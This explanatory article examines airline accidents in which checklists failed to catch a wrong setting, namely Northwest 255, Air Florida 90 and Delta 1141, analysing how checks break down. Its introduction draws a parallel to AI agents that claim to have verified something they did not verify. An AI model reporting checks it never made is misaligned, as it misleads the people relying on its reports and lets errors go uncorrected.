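# Air crashes in which the checklist failed to catch the error, and the parallel in AI agents

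## How a crew sets up an airliner and checks it before takeoff

An airline checklist is a short list of aircraft settings that the pilots read through together at fixed points in a flight, such as before starting the engines or taking off. It is meant to catch controls that somebody forgot or set wrongly. In several well-documented accidents, the relevant item was on the checklist, but the wrong setting still went uncorrected. The pilots skipped the item after an interruption, gave the standard answer without looking, or accurately reported a setting that nobody checked against the day's conditions. A similar fault occurs in AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. They sometimes write that they have verified something when they have not.

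The pilot's checklist became standard after the crash of the Boeing Model 299, a prototype bomber. The plane took off from Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935 with the control surface that raises and lowers its nose still locked, according to the official findings in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935). Checklists had been in scattered use for years, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), this accident led the US Army Air Corps to write them for takeoff, flight and landing, which made them routine.

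### Why a jet needs flaps and slats

A wing can make up for low speed by meeting the air at a steeper angle, but past a certain angle the airflow breaks away from the upper surface and lift falls off. This is a stall, and the speed at which an aircraft of a given weight reaches it is its stall speed. Designers shape a jet's wing for fast cruising, which gives it a high stall speed, so pilots change the wing's shape for takeoff by extending slats from the front edge and flaps from the rear edge. Both add lift, so the aircraft can take off at a lower speed and on less runway.

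The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, N312RC* describes a crash at Detroit on 16 August 1987 that killed 156 people. The crew had taken off with the flaps and slats retracted. The aircraft, a twin-engined McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (also known as the MD-82), weighed about 144,000 pounds (65 tonnes), and the crew planned to raise the nose, or "rotate", at 144 knots (267 km/h).

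| Wing setting | Stall speed | Rotation speed of 144 knots compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaps and slats retracted | 170 knots | 26 knots below |
| Slats at mid position | 130 knots | 14 knots above |
| Slats at mid position, flaps at 11° (the planned setting) | 122 to 124 knots | 20 to 22 knots above |

The slats do most of the work, and the DC-9-82's operating limits forbid a takeoff without them.

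The error is dangerous because the takeoff roll feels normal, and by the time a crew can feel that the flaps are not extended, they have used most of the runway. At Detroit the engines gave full thrust and the aircraft gained speed at the predicted rate until rotation. A correctly set DC-9-82 lifts off with its nose 6° to 8° up. This one left the ground at 168 knots with its nose between 11° and 12° up, about the angle at which the tail hits the runway. With the planned setting it would have cleared the first obstacle, a light pole 2,760 feet beyond the runway, by 600 feet.

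### From the gate to the runway

Two pilots fly a modern airliner, the captain in the left seat and the first officer in the right. Older types such as the Boeing 727 also carried a flight engineer, who sat behind them. Before departure the crew receive the final weight of the loaded aircraft. They use the weight, the temperature and the runway to work out the flap setting and the takeoff speeds.

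After that, the crew has little time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives a timeline for Flight 255. The aircraft left the gate at about 8:32 p.m., had both engines running and permission to taxi before 8:35, and received takeoff clearance at 8:44. Northwest's procedures required four checklists in that time: before start, after start, taxi and before takeoff. The crew also had to find their way across the airport, change radio frequencies and confirm that they could use a different runway from the one in their paperwork.

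At most airlines, the pilots first set the controls from memory, moving across the panels in a practised order called a flow, and then read a checklist to confirm the critical settings. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a NASA study that drew on 72 flights observed from the cockpit and interviews with pilots from seven airlines, calls this method challenge and response. One pilot reads a checklist item aloud, both pilots look at the control to verify it, and the other pilot announces how it is set. In a three-person cockpit, the flight engineer usually read the items.

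The method protects against errors in two ways. The checklist backs up the flow, so a pilot who forgets the flaps during the flow has a second chance to set them when the checklist reaches that item. The pilots also back each other up, so if one misreads the flap lever, the other can catch the mistake. This works only if the pilot reading the checklist also looks at the lever, because listening to the answer confirms only what the other pilot said. When airlines stopped using flight engineers, some gave up this second protection for parts of the flight by letting one pilot both read and answer the items.

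In another method, the do-list, the crew set nothing beforehand. One pilot reads an item, the other sets the control and says so, and they move on to the next. If an interruption makes them miss an item, no earlier flow will have set that control. Degani and Wiener found that most airlines preferred challenge and response or a mixture of the two methods.

A crew member also has to start each checklist. At Northwest, the captain had to call for every ground checklist by name, and the first officer had to prompt him if he did not. In practice, pilots rely on cues from outside the procedure. The closing of the passenger doors reminds them to run the before-start checklist, the clearance to taxi reminds them of the taxi checklist, and the painted line short of the runway reminds them of the before-takeoff checklist. Using these cues is mostly a personal habit, and it works as long as the crew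 are free to notice them.

On Northwest's DC-9-82s, the first officer moved the flap lever as the aircraft began to taxi, without needing an order from the captain. The taxi checklist was the only pre-takeoff checklist with a flap item, according to the FAA, so it was the only time the captain was scheduled to look at the flaps.

Opinions differ on how many items a checklist should include. One carrier's DC-9-50 had 81 items from engine start to takeoff, and its pilots worried about poor checklist discipline on short flights. For the ground phase of the Boeing 757, one airline used 50 items and another used 13. Supporters of long lists argue that a checklist can't help a crew catch a missed item unless that item is on it. Opponents argue that pilots who run the lists up to ten times a day may start choosing for themselves which items matter. Boeing favoured the short list and left off whatever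 the 757's computers monitored. Critics told Degani and Wiener that computers fail too, and pointed to the crash at Detroit and a Delta crash at Dallas the following year, in which the takeoff warnings had failed to sound.

### The takeoff warning and the recorders

That warning is the last safeguard before the aircraft leaves the ground. The current US rule, the *Takeoff warning system* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an alarm that sounds automatically early in the takeoff roll if the flaps or slats are outside the approved range, or if the spoilers, speed brakes or pitch trim would make the takeoff unsafe. The rule does not list ice protection or cabin pressure, so a crew who set either incorrectly may get no such alarm.

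American regulators have required the warning system in new designs since 1978. The FAA's *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems* (1993) quotes the original rulemaking, which intended the system to serve as "back-up for the checklist", especially when something interrupts the checklist or delays the takeoff.

On the DC-9-82, the crew dial the planned flap setting into a small computer on the pedestal between the seats. An alarm sounds when the aircraft is on the ground, either throttle has moved at least a third of its travel, and the flap lever does not match the dialled setting. The pilots hear a horn and then a synthetic voice that names the faulty item. The alarm would not sound if the crew dialled in the wrong takeoff setting and then matched the lever to it.

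The takeoff warning also needs electricity. At Detroit the crew had dialled in 11° correctly, but no power reached the warning unit, and investigators never established why. For years the FAA had treated such alarms as aids whose failure did no harm by itself, and accepted about a one in a thousand chance of failure per flight hour. In 1993, after several wrongly set aircraft had crashed without a warning, it judged that standard too weak for takeoff alarms. That judgement seems right, because a failed alarm, though harmless on other flights, gives no warning to a crew that has forgotten the flaps.

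Most of what we know about these last minutes comes from two recorders. The flight data recorder stores speeds, angles, engine thrust and the positions of control surfaces. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds, so it is the main evidence of how a crew ran a checklist. The recorders matter because even expert witnesses can be wrong. At Detroit, two Northwest first officers waiting in other aircraft near the runway had a clear view of Flight 255. Both told the NTSB that they had seen its flaps extended, as they normally are on a departing airliner. The data recorder and the wreckage showed that the flaps were fully retracted.

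A sound missing from a recording can also be evidence. The DC-9-82 has two synthetic voices that announce "stall", each with its own power supply. Sound analysis found only one of them on the Detroit recording. The missing voice shared its supply with the takeoff warning, which was also silent, so investigators concluded that the supply had no power, according to the FAA. The recording captures what the pilots said and when they said it, but not where they were looking, which is a serious limit for studying checklists. Investigators have to infer where the pilots looked from clues such as the time between a question and its answer.

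### The four steps of a real check

One pilot can say "flaps" and the other can answer with a number without either of them having checked anything. For a check to stop an error, four things have to happen:

1. Someone raises the item.
2. Someone reads its present state.
3. Someone compares that state with what conditions require.
4. Someone acts on a mismatch.

The scheme is this reference's own. Degani and Wiener divide the work into reading the item, accomplishing it and responding. Their middle step covers the second and third steps of the scheme used here, which are separated because a crew can do one without the other. Pilots complete the whole sequence nearly every time, but each step can fail alone. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) estimates that deviations occur in probably well under one percent of opportunities.

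A pilot **raises the item** by reading it from the card, in this case the word "flaps". At Detroit nobody read it out, because the crew never ran the taxi checklist. A paper card makes such an omission easy because it has no marks showing which items are done. After an interruption, the crew can rely only on memory to find their place in the list.

To check the flaps on a DC-9-82, a pilot looks at the flap lever, a gauge that shows the flaps' actual position, and a blue light that comes on when the lever and slats are set for takeoff. He may give the usual answer without looking, or he may look straight at the lever and see the setting he expects. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed admitted to the second error. For example, a pilot may see a lever at 0 as being at 5, and call it as 5, because it has always been at 5 at that point in the checklist. Degani and Wiener recommend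 answering with the actual value wherever possible, because "set" or "checked" is too easy to say automatically. Calling out a number can also become a habit, but it gives the other pilot something specific to dispute.

The crew must also check that the flap setting suits the conditions. One pilot described a failure of this check to NASA's confidential reporting system. On a 95-degree day (35°C), with the aircraft at its maximum weight, the crew worked out that they needed flaps 5 instead of their usual flaps 1, and both pilots acknowledged it. Both then set up for flaps 1 and acknowledged flaps 1 on the takeoff checklist. Their response matched the actual setting but not the one they had agreed on. The pilot noticed halfway down the runway and moved the flap lever during the takeoff roll.

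**Acting on the mismatch.** The crew must move the lever and see the gauge and the light change to match, or stay off the runway. Another crew reported selecting 5° of flap instead of the 15° they needed, missing the error at first on the checklist, and correcting it before they called the taxi list complete. When someone notices and corrects an error like this, investigators say the crew "trapped" it.

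The takeoff warning automates the first three steps. Moving the throttle triggers the check, a sensor detects the lever's position, and a circuit compares that position with the dialled setting. The pilots must still do the fourth step. In 1999, the crew of LAPA Flight 3142, a Boeing 737, began their takeoff run at Buenos Aires with the flaps retracted. The alarm sounded, but they continued the takeoff, and 67 people died in the crash.

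## Air Florida 90, Washington, January 1982: anti-ice answered "off"

On 13 January 1982 a Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in falling snow, barely climbed, and hit a bridge three-quarters of a nautical mile (1.4 km) beyond the runway. About twenty minutes before takeoff, the captain had answered a checklist item about the engines' ice protection by saying, accurately, that it was off. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc., Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (report AAR-82-08, 1982).

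### From the de-icing truck to the bridge

Air Florida Flight 90 was due to leave for Fort Lauderdale, via Tampa, at 2:15 p.m. with 74 passengers and five crew. The airport closed from 1:38 to 2:53 while ploughs cleared the runway. American Airlines staff, who serviced the aircraft under contract, began spraying it with a heated mixture of glycol and water at about 2:20. The captain stopped them when he learned that the airport would reopen later than planned. They started again between 2:45 and 2:50 and finished at 3:10, with snow still falling.

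At 3:25 a tug tried to push the aircraft back from the gate, but the tug's wheels couldn't grip the icy ramp. The crew started the engines and used reverse thrust to help, although the tug operator told them American Airlines' policy forbade it. The engines blew snow and slush forward for 30 to 90 seconds, but the aircraft didn't move. A second tug moved it at 3:35.

By 3:38 both engines were running again and the crew were reading the after-start checklist. At 3:38:16 the first officer called "anti-ice" and the captain answered "off". Six seconds later the ground controller radioed, and the crew told him they were ready to taxi.

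Sixteen aircraft were waiting to depart when Flight 90 joined the queue behind a New York Air DC-9. The pilots spent much of the next quarter of an hour talking about ice. The captain kept close behind the DC-9 so that its exhaust would clear the snow from his wings. At 3:47 he said he had "a little" on his side, and the first officer said he had "about a quarter to half an inch" along the whole of his. At 3:53 the first officer called de-icing "a losing battle".

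The pilots began the pre-takeoff checklist at 3:57:42 and finished it at 3:59:22. Two seconds later, the tower cleared them for takeoff and asked them not to delay, because another airliner was two and a half miles from landing on the same runway. The engines spooled up at 3:59:46, while the aircraft was still turning to line up. It left the ground late. The stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of an approaching stall, activated almost immediately and continued until the aircraft struck the 14th Street Bridge at 4:01 and fell into the frozen Potomac. Seventy passengers, four of the crew and four people in vehicles on the bridge died. Four passengers and a flight attendant survived.

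### A true answer

Most of the investigators who transcribed the cockpit recording heard the captain say "off", but they put the word in parentheses to mark it as doubtful. The NTSB asked the FBI's audio laboratory to examine that part of the tape independently, and the laboratory also concluded that the word was "off".

The wreckage also suggests that the engine anti-ice was off. When a pilot switches it on in a 737, electric motors open three valves on each engine and let hot air through to the inlet. Four of the six valves were closed, and an impact does not readily move motor-driven valves. A fifth was open and turned freely, and searchers did not recover the sixth. The engine sound during the takeoff, discussed below, is also consistent only with the system being off.

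The doubt over the word matters because "on" would have been a different error. A captain who says "on" when the switch is off has answered without looking. This captain reported the switch correctly, so he did check it, but he failed at the third step, comparing the setting with what the conditions required.

It was debatable whether the flight manual required engine anti-ice that afternoon. The manual required it in icing conditions, which meant an air temperature below 46°F (8°C), a wet-bulb temperature (which takes account of humidity) below 39°F (4°C), and visible moisture such as fog, rain or wet snow. Snow counted as wet only at 30°F (−1°C) or above, and the temperature that afternoon was 24°F (−4°C). A pilot who took the definition literally could have defended "off" on the ground that the snow was dry. The airport's field report at 3:25 described "dry snow" on unploughed surfaces,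 but the de-icing crew described the half inch they had found on the aircraft as wet.

The NTSB held that the pilots should have judged the snow to be wet, because they had felt how slippery the ramp was, worried about snow sticking to the wings, and later noticed icicles on other aircraft. The NTSB also noted that no rule restricted using engine anti-ice on the ground and that the system reduced takeoff performance only slightly, so a careful crew would have switched it on in doubtful weather. The second argument is stronger because it does not require the crew to disregard a figure in their manual.

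The evidence that the captain answered by rote is reasonable but indirect. His answer "seemed without hesitation" to investigators, and the recording contains no discussion of whether the weather called for anti-ice. The captain had made only eight takeoffs or landings in freezing or near-freezing precipitation since becoming a 737 captain, and the first officer had made only two at Air Florida. Much of the captain's flying had been in the southern United States, where "off" would nearly always have been the right answer. An examiner had also failed him in 1980 on several points, including checklist use, though he passed a repeat check that August.

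The recording doesn't show why the captain answered "off." He may have decided against using anti-ice before the first officer reached the item. The FAA's *Air Florida Flight 90, N62AF* treats it that way, listing "the decision not to use anti-ice" among the crew's errors. The NTSB was more cautious and found no evidence that the crew had considered using it.

Events in the queue give the cautious version some support. At 3:49 the first officer noticed that the readings for the two engines differed and attributed this to hot exhaust from the DC-9. Two minutes later he remarked that the reading had settled down. The NTSB believed that the thrust gauge had become erratic as ice formed on a probe in the engine inlet, then steadied once the ice had sealed the probe. Neither pilot mentioned engine anti-ice after the checklist. If they had considered engine icing at 3:38, they would probably have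 thought of it again at 3:49. But the NTSB also suggested that they had a poor grasp of how turbine engines behave in the cold, which would also explain their silence, so it remains an inference that the answer was rote.

Engine anti-ice was on the after-start checklist but not on the taxi and takeoff checklist, so the crew had no scheduled prompt to check the switch again before taking off, 21 minutes of snowfall later. The NTSB thought that turning the system on even that late would probably have averted the accident, but it could only speculate about whether another checklist item would have led the crew to do so. It left the missing item out of its list of causes because it expected a professional crew to check anti-ice in those conditions whether or not the checklist included it. Even with the extra item, the crew could have answered "off" again if the first answer was a reflex.

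### Why the thrust gauge read 2.04

Pilots of this 737 set takeoff thrust by engine pressure ratio (EPR), the pressure at the engine's exhaust divided by the pressure at its inlet. The correct EPR for Flight 90 was 2.04. A small probe in the engine's nose cone measures the inlet pressure, and hot air from the anti-ice system keeps the probe clear of ice.

If ice plugs the probe, the sensor instead picks up the pressure inside the nose cone through a small vent hole in the line. That pressure is lower than what an open probe measures, because an open probe faces the incoming air and registers the push of its motion. The gauge then divides the exhaust pressure by too small a number, and the ratio comes out too high.

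Investigators measured the error on a similar 737 at Boeing. They taped over the inlet pressure probe on one engine and moved its throttle until the gauge read 2.04. Then they adjusted the other engine, with its probe clear, until its fan speed, exhaust temperature and fuel flow matched the first engine's. The second engine's gauge read 1.70. Because both engines were producing the same thrust, the blocked probe was registering about 83 percent of the true inlet pressure (1.70 ÷ 2.04).

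Nothing on Flight 90 recorded engine thrust. The flight data recorder, an old model with a faulty drive, scratched altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration onto foil. The NTSB worked out the thrust from engine noise picked up by the cockpit microphone. Fan blades produce a tone whose pitch depends on their number and speed. During the takeoff roll the tone was between 3,100 and 3,250 hertz, which corresponds to a fan speed of 80 to 84 percent of the maximum. In the Boeing tests, engines running at an EPR of 1.70 to 1.74 made a tone in the same range. The crew had confirmed a target of 2.04 a few minutes earlier, so they most likely adjusted the throttles until the gauges showed 2.04.

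The aircraft's performance matched the lower figure.

| | Normal 737 at that weight and in those conditions | Flight 90 |
|---|---|---|
| EPR delivered | 2.04 | about 1.70 |
| Thrust per engine | 14,500 lb | about 10,750 lb |
| Time from start of roll to lift-off | about 30 seconds | about 45 seconds |
| Runway used | about 3,500 ft (1,070 m) | about 5,400 ft (1,650 m) |
| First rate of climb | over 2,000 ft a minute | about 1,200 ft a minute, briefly |

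The runway was 6,869 feet (2,094 m) long, so the aircraft had used nearly four-fifths of it.

Switching on the anti-ice would have helped even if the crew had done it too late to melt the ice. The hot air flows into the nose cone and raises the pressure at the vent, so with a blocked probe the thrust gauge reads low instead of high. The crew would have pushed the throttles forward, failed to reach a reading of 2.04, and almost certainly abandoned the takeoff to find out why.

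After the accident, the NTSB heard of several other 737 takeoffs with blocked probes. In most, the anti-ice had been on, and the crews stopped because the EPR did not reach the target. In a few, it had been off, and the crews stopped because they noticed the other engine gauges were too low. At least one crew noticed nothing until the aircraft climbed poorly, then turned on the anti-ice and saw the EPR reading drop.

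### The first officer's doubts

The first officer was flying, so it was the captain's job to watch the engine gauges. As the first officer brought the throttles up, the EPR needles probably overshot 2.04 and he eased the throttles back. At 3:59:58, about 12 seconds after the engines began to spool up, he said, "God, look at that thing, that don't seem right, does it?" A few seconds later he said it was not right. "Yes it is, there's eighty," the captain replied, reading the airspeed in knots. "Naw, I don't think that's right," the first officer said. About nine seconds later he conceded that "maybe it is", and then, after the captain called 120 knots, he said, "I don't know."

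He never said what "that thing" was. The NTSB concluded that both pilots had seen the overshoot, and that the throttles were not where they normally sat for that reading. The FAA account adds the weak engine noise and the slow acceleration as possibilities. Accounts also differ on why the captain said "real cold, real cold" as the engines spooled up. He may have been looking at the exhaust temperatures, which were low because the thrust was low. The NTSB thought he was more likely attributing the high EPR to the cold air outside. If so, it was the second time in ten minutes that one of the pilots had found a harmless explanation for an odd engine reading.

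Other gauges on the same panel gave evidence that the EPR readings were wrong. In the Boeing tests, the needles for fan speed, core speed, exhaust temperature and fuel flow were 15° to 42° away from their normal takeoff positions. But crews did not work out target figures for those gauges, and Air Florida's manual presented fan speed mainly as a substitute for a broken EPR gauge. The two engines also gave similar readings, so neither one looked faulty. The NTSB accepted that the pilots would have had trouble diagnosing the problem and called the first officer "astute" for noticing it.

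It did not accept that the crew needed a diagnosis before stopping. Seeing that something is wrong is enough reason to stop, and a crew can work out the cause afterwards. The crew had room to stop. The aircraft had covered about 1,250 feet when it reached 80 knots, and could have stopped in less than another 2,000 feet on an extremely slippery surface. According to the engineering analysis, the crew could have stopped on the runway even from 120 knots.

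At Air Florida only the captain could reject a takeoff. The company's written procedure covered an engine failure, an engine fire and a takeoff warning, but not readings that merely looked odd. The captain also knew that another aircraft was close behind, and it touched down before Flight 90 had left the ground. The NTSB doubted that the aircraft behind explained his first response, because its crew did not report crossing the approach lights until after the first officer had raised his concerns. Nothing on the recording indicates that the captain considered stopping.

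The first officer never said "stop" or "reject", and he partly withdrew his objection. People who knew him told investigators that he would not hesitate to speak up if he knew something specific was wrong. Here he was only generally uneasy, and the captain had just told him that everything was fine. Air Florida gave its pilots no training in assertiveness or in managing a crew, and federal rules did not require any, although the NTSB had recommended such training in June 1979.

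It also thought the captain had missed some of the experience pilots normally gain as first officers. Air Florida was growing fast and promoted first officers to captain after about two years on average. In an informal survey of the major airlines, the average was 14 years.

The pre-takeoff checklist was of little use against this second problem. The crew confirmed the right thrust target, 2.04, and set the engines so that the gauges matched it. The crew's answer about anti-ice had accurately described a wrong setting, but the thrust gauges themselves were wrong, so a pilot could discover the error only by looking at something else.

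### How much each failure mattered

The NTSB's probable cause had three parts: the crew's failure to use engine anti-ice, their decision to take off with snow or ice on the wings, and the captain's failure to reject the takeoff when the first officer questioned the instruments. The contributing factors it listed were the long wait after de-icing, the 737's tendency to pitch up when its wings are contaminated, and the crew's limited winter experience. The FAA account instead attributes the loss of control to snow and ice on the wings and treats the shortage of thrust as a contributor.

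The NTSB concluded that neither low thrust nor snow on the wings would probably have caused the crash alone. Even with thrust as low as an EPR of 1.70, a 737 without snow on its wings should have climbed at more than 1,000 feet a minute at 145 knots. Snow raises the stall speed, and Flight 90's stick shaker started at about 145 knots instead of the 133 or so expected at its weight. By then the nose had come up too far and the aircraft was close to a stall, but the NTSB believed the crew could have recovered from the effects of the snow with full takeoff thrust.

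Some of that belief comes from tests in a Boeing simulator, which included the lost lift and added drag of an icy wing but did not vary the pitching effect. The test pilots had to hold the control column back to keep the stall warning going, whereas the real crew were apparently struggling to get the nose down. The NTSB acknowledged that the simulator's control forces might not have been representative. Its confidence that the crew could have coped with snow alone is better supported by the 22 reports it knew of since 1970 of 737s pitching up or rolling after takeoff in icing weather. In most of those cases, the crews had regained control.

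The captain's attempt to clean the wings may also have helped to block the probes. The flight manual advised pilots to leave extra distance behind other aircraft on snowy taxiways, but he had stayed close behind the DC-9. The NTSB thought its exhaust may have turned loose snow, which might otherwise have blown off during takeoff, into slush that froze on the front edges of the wings and on the engines' nose cones.

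When the stall warning began in the air, the crew tried to lower the nose but did not apply full thrust, because the false reading still led them to believe the engines were at their limit. Simulator tests suggested that full thrust at that moment would probably have saved the aircraft.

Of the three causes, only the first was a failure of the checklist. It was also the easiest to fix, since the crew only had to switch on the anti-ice while the aircraft was standing still. Both pilots had also seen snow on the wings, and they took off even though federal regulations forbade doing so with snow adhering to the wings. They had already been delayed an hour and three-quarters, going back for more de-icing would have meant another long wait, and the aircraft ahead of them were taking off safely.

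### Recommendations and a new definition

Fifteen days after the crash, the NTSB sent the FAA its first ten recommendations, on topics including blocked engine probes, the limits of de-icing fluid, and traffic control in bad weather. The NTSB wanted procedures and training to stress the proper use of engine anti-ice and cross-checking every engine gauge.

The NTSB issued eleven more recommendations in August, in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-82-79 through -89*. It argued that the checklists of all transport aircraft deserved another review, to determine whether they included every item that mattered for safety. It asked for better training on how small amounts of ice affect a wing, and for measures to protect the 737 before the next winter, either extra takeoff speed or a way to heat the front edges of the wings on the ground. It also repeated a 1972 request for runway signs marking the distance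 remaining, which a crew could use to judge their acceleration without relying on an engine gauge.

The change to the flight manuals bears most directly on the captain's answer. According to the FAA, the old 737-200 text left it unclear whether the engine anti-ice had to be on during ground operations. The revised text requires it during all ground and flight operations in icing conditions, and defines those on the ground as 50°F (10°C) or below with visible moisture "in any form", which removes the distinction between wet and dry snow. A pilot can now decide from the temperature and the visible weather, and at 24°F in a snowstorm the anti-ice must be on. The manual also now includes a warning that EPR reads higher than it really is when the anti-ice is off and the probe is blocked.

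## Delta 1141, Dallas, August 1988: "Fifteen, fifteen, green light"

Unlike Air Florida's captain, who truthfully reported a wrong setting, the first officer of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 reported a setting that nobody had made. Less than a minute before the takeoff run, he gave the correct response to the flap item, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", while the flaps were fully retracted. The Boeing 727 crashed just beyond the runway at Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988, and 14 of the 108 people aboard died. All three men in the cockpit survived, so the NTSB had their testimony as well as the cockpit recording.

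### A long taxi and a hurried checklist

The flight left the gate for Salt Lake City at 8:30 a.m. with a captain, a first officer and a second officer, Delta's name for the flight engineer. The crew started all three engines, but the captain shut down No. 3 to save fuel when he saw they would have to wait.

On Delta's 727s the first officer set the flaps after leaving the ramp and did not have to announce it. According to the NTSB, something interrupted him at each point when he would normally have set them. First a controller told the crew to give way to another Delta aircraft, and he and the captain began discussing where it was. When they moved off again, the second officer started the taxi checklist, which kept the first officer busy responding. Right after that, he began a long conversation with a flight attendant.

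A recent change in procedure may have made the flaps easier to forget. Until March 1988, Delta's crews extended them only after all three engines were running. The first officer had qualified for the position in December 1987, under that rule. If he still relied on the old cue, he had no prompt to set the flaps until the crew restarted the No. 3 engine, about a minute before the tower called them onto the runway. This is a guess, and the NTSB did not list the change among its findings.

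Because of the shutdown, the crew also postponed the rest of the taxi checklist, including the flap item. At 8:57:08 the second officer told the cabin that they were fourth in line. The restarted engine's generator came on at 8:58:23. Fifteen seconds later, the tower told Flight 1141 to taxi onto runway 18L and hold, which moved it past the aircraft ahead. The tower cleared it for takeoff at 8:59:17.

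The crew had expected more time. They had run their earlier checklists at a measured pace, but the recording shows them hurrying through this one. The second officer got through ten items in 22 seconds, and the flaps were the second item. He began with the shoulder harnesses at 8:58:46 and announced at 8:59:08 that the before-takeoff checklist was complete.

### What the first officer's answer meant

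The first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light" less than a second after hearing "flaps". A 727 has inboard and outboard flaps on the rear edge of each wing, with a separate hydraulic motor for each set. The two "fifteens" meant that the inboard and outboard gauges both showed 15°. "Green light" meant that a lamp beside the gauges was lit, as it is when the slats and flaps on the front edge of the wing are extended.

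The crew answered with actual values, as Degani and Wiener later recommended, but this did not help. Delta's 727 crews usually took off with flaps at 15°, and the light was always green when the slats were out, so a pilot could recite the whole answer from memory.

All three men told the NTSB's public hearing that they would have checked the gauges and the light by habit, but none specifically remembered doing so that morning. The first and second officers described other occasions when a pilot had given the expected flap answer instead of the actual setting. In the second officer's example, a first officer had answered 25° when the flaps were at 15°.

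The gauges were easy to misread at a glance. Each had one needle for each wing. Both needles pointed to nine o'clock at 0° and to three o'clock at 15°, so they were matched and horizontal in either case. The NTSB accepted that a pilot might miss the difference. It had much more trouble explaining how the first officer could look at an unlit lamp and call it green, and concluded that he had answered without looking.

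That conclusion is probably right, although the NTSB also acknowledged that nobody could know where the first officer had looked. If he had looked and seen only what he expected, he would have had to misread two gauges and a lamp in under a second.

The other two men were in no position to correct him, because the captain was probably watching the taxiway as he steered onto the runway and the second officer was reading the next item, "flight controls". The first officer answered about a second later with "tops and bottoms are checked". The recording contains no sound of anyone moving the controls. Delta's simulator instructors taught captains "by inference" to look at the flaps while testing the rudder during this item, but no written procedure required it.

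### How investigators established that the flaps were up

The wreckage showed that the flaps were up when the aircraft hit the ground. The flap lever was in the 0° slot. Moving it there from 15° required lifting it, moving it to 2°, pushing it down under a gate and lifting it again, so the impact was unlikely to have moved it. The screws that drive the flaps were within a turn or two of fully retracted, and a blow to the flaps cannot turn them. The outer ailerons were also locked, as they are when the flaps are up.

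Someone could still have raised the flaps during the takeoff. The crew said that nobody had, and the recording contains no identifiable sound of the flap lever moving in either direction. Retracting the flaps from 15° takes about 20 seconds, and the NTSB reasoned that there was too little time for that between the first stall warning and the impact. But the stall warning lasted just over 20 seconds, so the timing is close, and the way the aircraft flew is better evidence.

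Some parties to the investigation suggested that the first officer had set the lever to 15° but only the outboard flaps had moved, and that the crew then raised the flaps to try to save the aircraft. This "split flap" theory fitted several odd facts. The takeoff alarm sensed the outboard flaps, so it would have stayed silent. A valve that stops the inboard flaps when the two sides do not match was in the stopped position. A passenger with some experience of flying light aircraft also thought he had seen the flaps extended.

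The NTSB tested the theory by calculating how a 727 of that weight would fly in each configuration. A demonstration flight in March 1989 confirmed the wind-tunnel figures used in the calculations.

| Configuration | Lift-off speed | Angle at which the stall warning starts | Angle at which the wing stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaps at 15°, slats extended | 144 knots | 14° | 17° to 18° |
| Outboard flaps at 15°, inboard flaps up, slats extended | about 150 knots | 11° | about 18° |
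| Flaps and slats retracted | 158 to 159 knots | 11° | about 14° |

Flight 1141 left the ground at 158 knots, some 800 feet (245 m) further down the runway than normal. The stick shaker started within two seconds. About two seconds after that, the aircraft rolled sharply and its right wingtip hit the runway. Disturbed air from the stalling wing flowed into the engines and made them surge, which the captain heard as "two explosions". With split flaps, the aircraft would have had a wide margin between the stick-shaker warning and the stall, and would have been about 100 feet (30 m) up and climbing ten seconds after lift-off. It would not have rolled suddenly, and the engines would not have surged.

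At normal takeoff speed and a nose-up angle of 10°, flaps at 15° would have given the aircraft about 53,000 pounds more lift than it weighed. With the flaps up, the lift was 984 pounds less than the aircraft's weight. The aircraft therefore stayed on the runway until it was fast enough to leave the ground, and then had almost no lift to spare for a climb.

In July 1989, Delta accepted responsibility because the crew had not set the flaps and slats "as required by established Delta practices and procedures". The Los Angeles Times quoted Delta's statement in *Failed to Set Flaps in Texas Crash, Delta Says*.

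### The takeoff alarm and the unlit arming light

The 727's takeoff alarm should have sounded as the captain pushed the throttles forward. On this aircraft, moving the No. 3 throttle turned a cam, which pressed a button against the plunger of an electrical switch. The switch armed the alarm, and a horn would sound if the outboard flaps were set below 5° or certain slats were not extended.

When investigators tested the switch, it made no electrical contact the first two times they pressed it and worked on the third. During a later examination, the button sometimes slid off the plunger or pressed it without tripping the switch. Somebody had bent the switch's adjusting tab by 15° to 20°, although Boeing's maintenance manual allowed only a quarter of a degree. A Boeing service bulletin permitted bending without giving a limit. Investigators also found a blue-green deposit that looked like corrosion.

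Boeing thought the button had probably not slipped before the investigation, because the plunger lacked the repeated scratches that slipping would have left. It accepted that contamination could have stopped the switch from working. The NTSB concluded that either contamination or misalignment had most likely caused the switch to fail.

On 11 August, 20 days before the crash, the horn was weak and intermittent during a test as the throttles moved forward. Mechanics replaced the horn, which was easy to reach, and returned the aircraft to service. The old horn worked normally on the bench after cleaning. The NTSB could not establish whether anyone had checked the rest of the circuit, and thought the real fault might have remained.

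In 1979, Boeing had offered airlines another design, which armed the takeoff warning by engine pressure ratio instead of throttle position. Western Airlines converted its 727s. Delta decided it did not need the change, and after merging with Western it flew both types. After Northwest 255 crashed at Detroit, the FAA prepared a bulletin telling its inspectors to review each airline's takeoff warnings and have them tested. The FAA approved the bulletin in June 1988, but it did not reach the office responsible for Delta until 30 August, the day before Flight 1141 crashed. The inspector mailed it to Delta on 14 September. A later FAA survey of 1,190 Boeing 727s found 35 faults in their takeoff warnings and traced 12 to the throttle switch.

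The second officer had another clue that the flaps were up. The 727 has a system called auto pack trip, which shuts off the air conditioning if an engine loses thrust during takeoff so that the remaining engines can give full power. It arms only if the inboard flaps are at least partly extended, and a green light on the second officer's panel shows that it is armed. He noticed that the light stayed dark when the captain applied thrust, but he said nothing.

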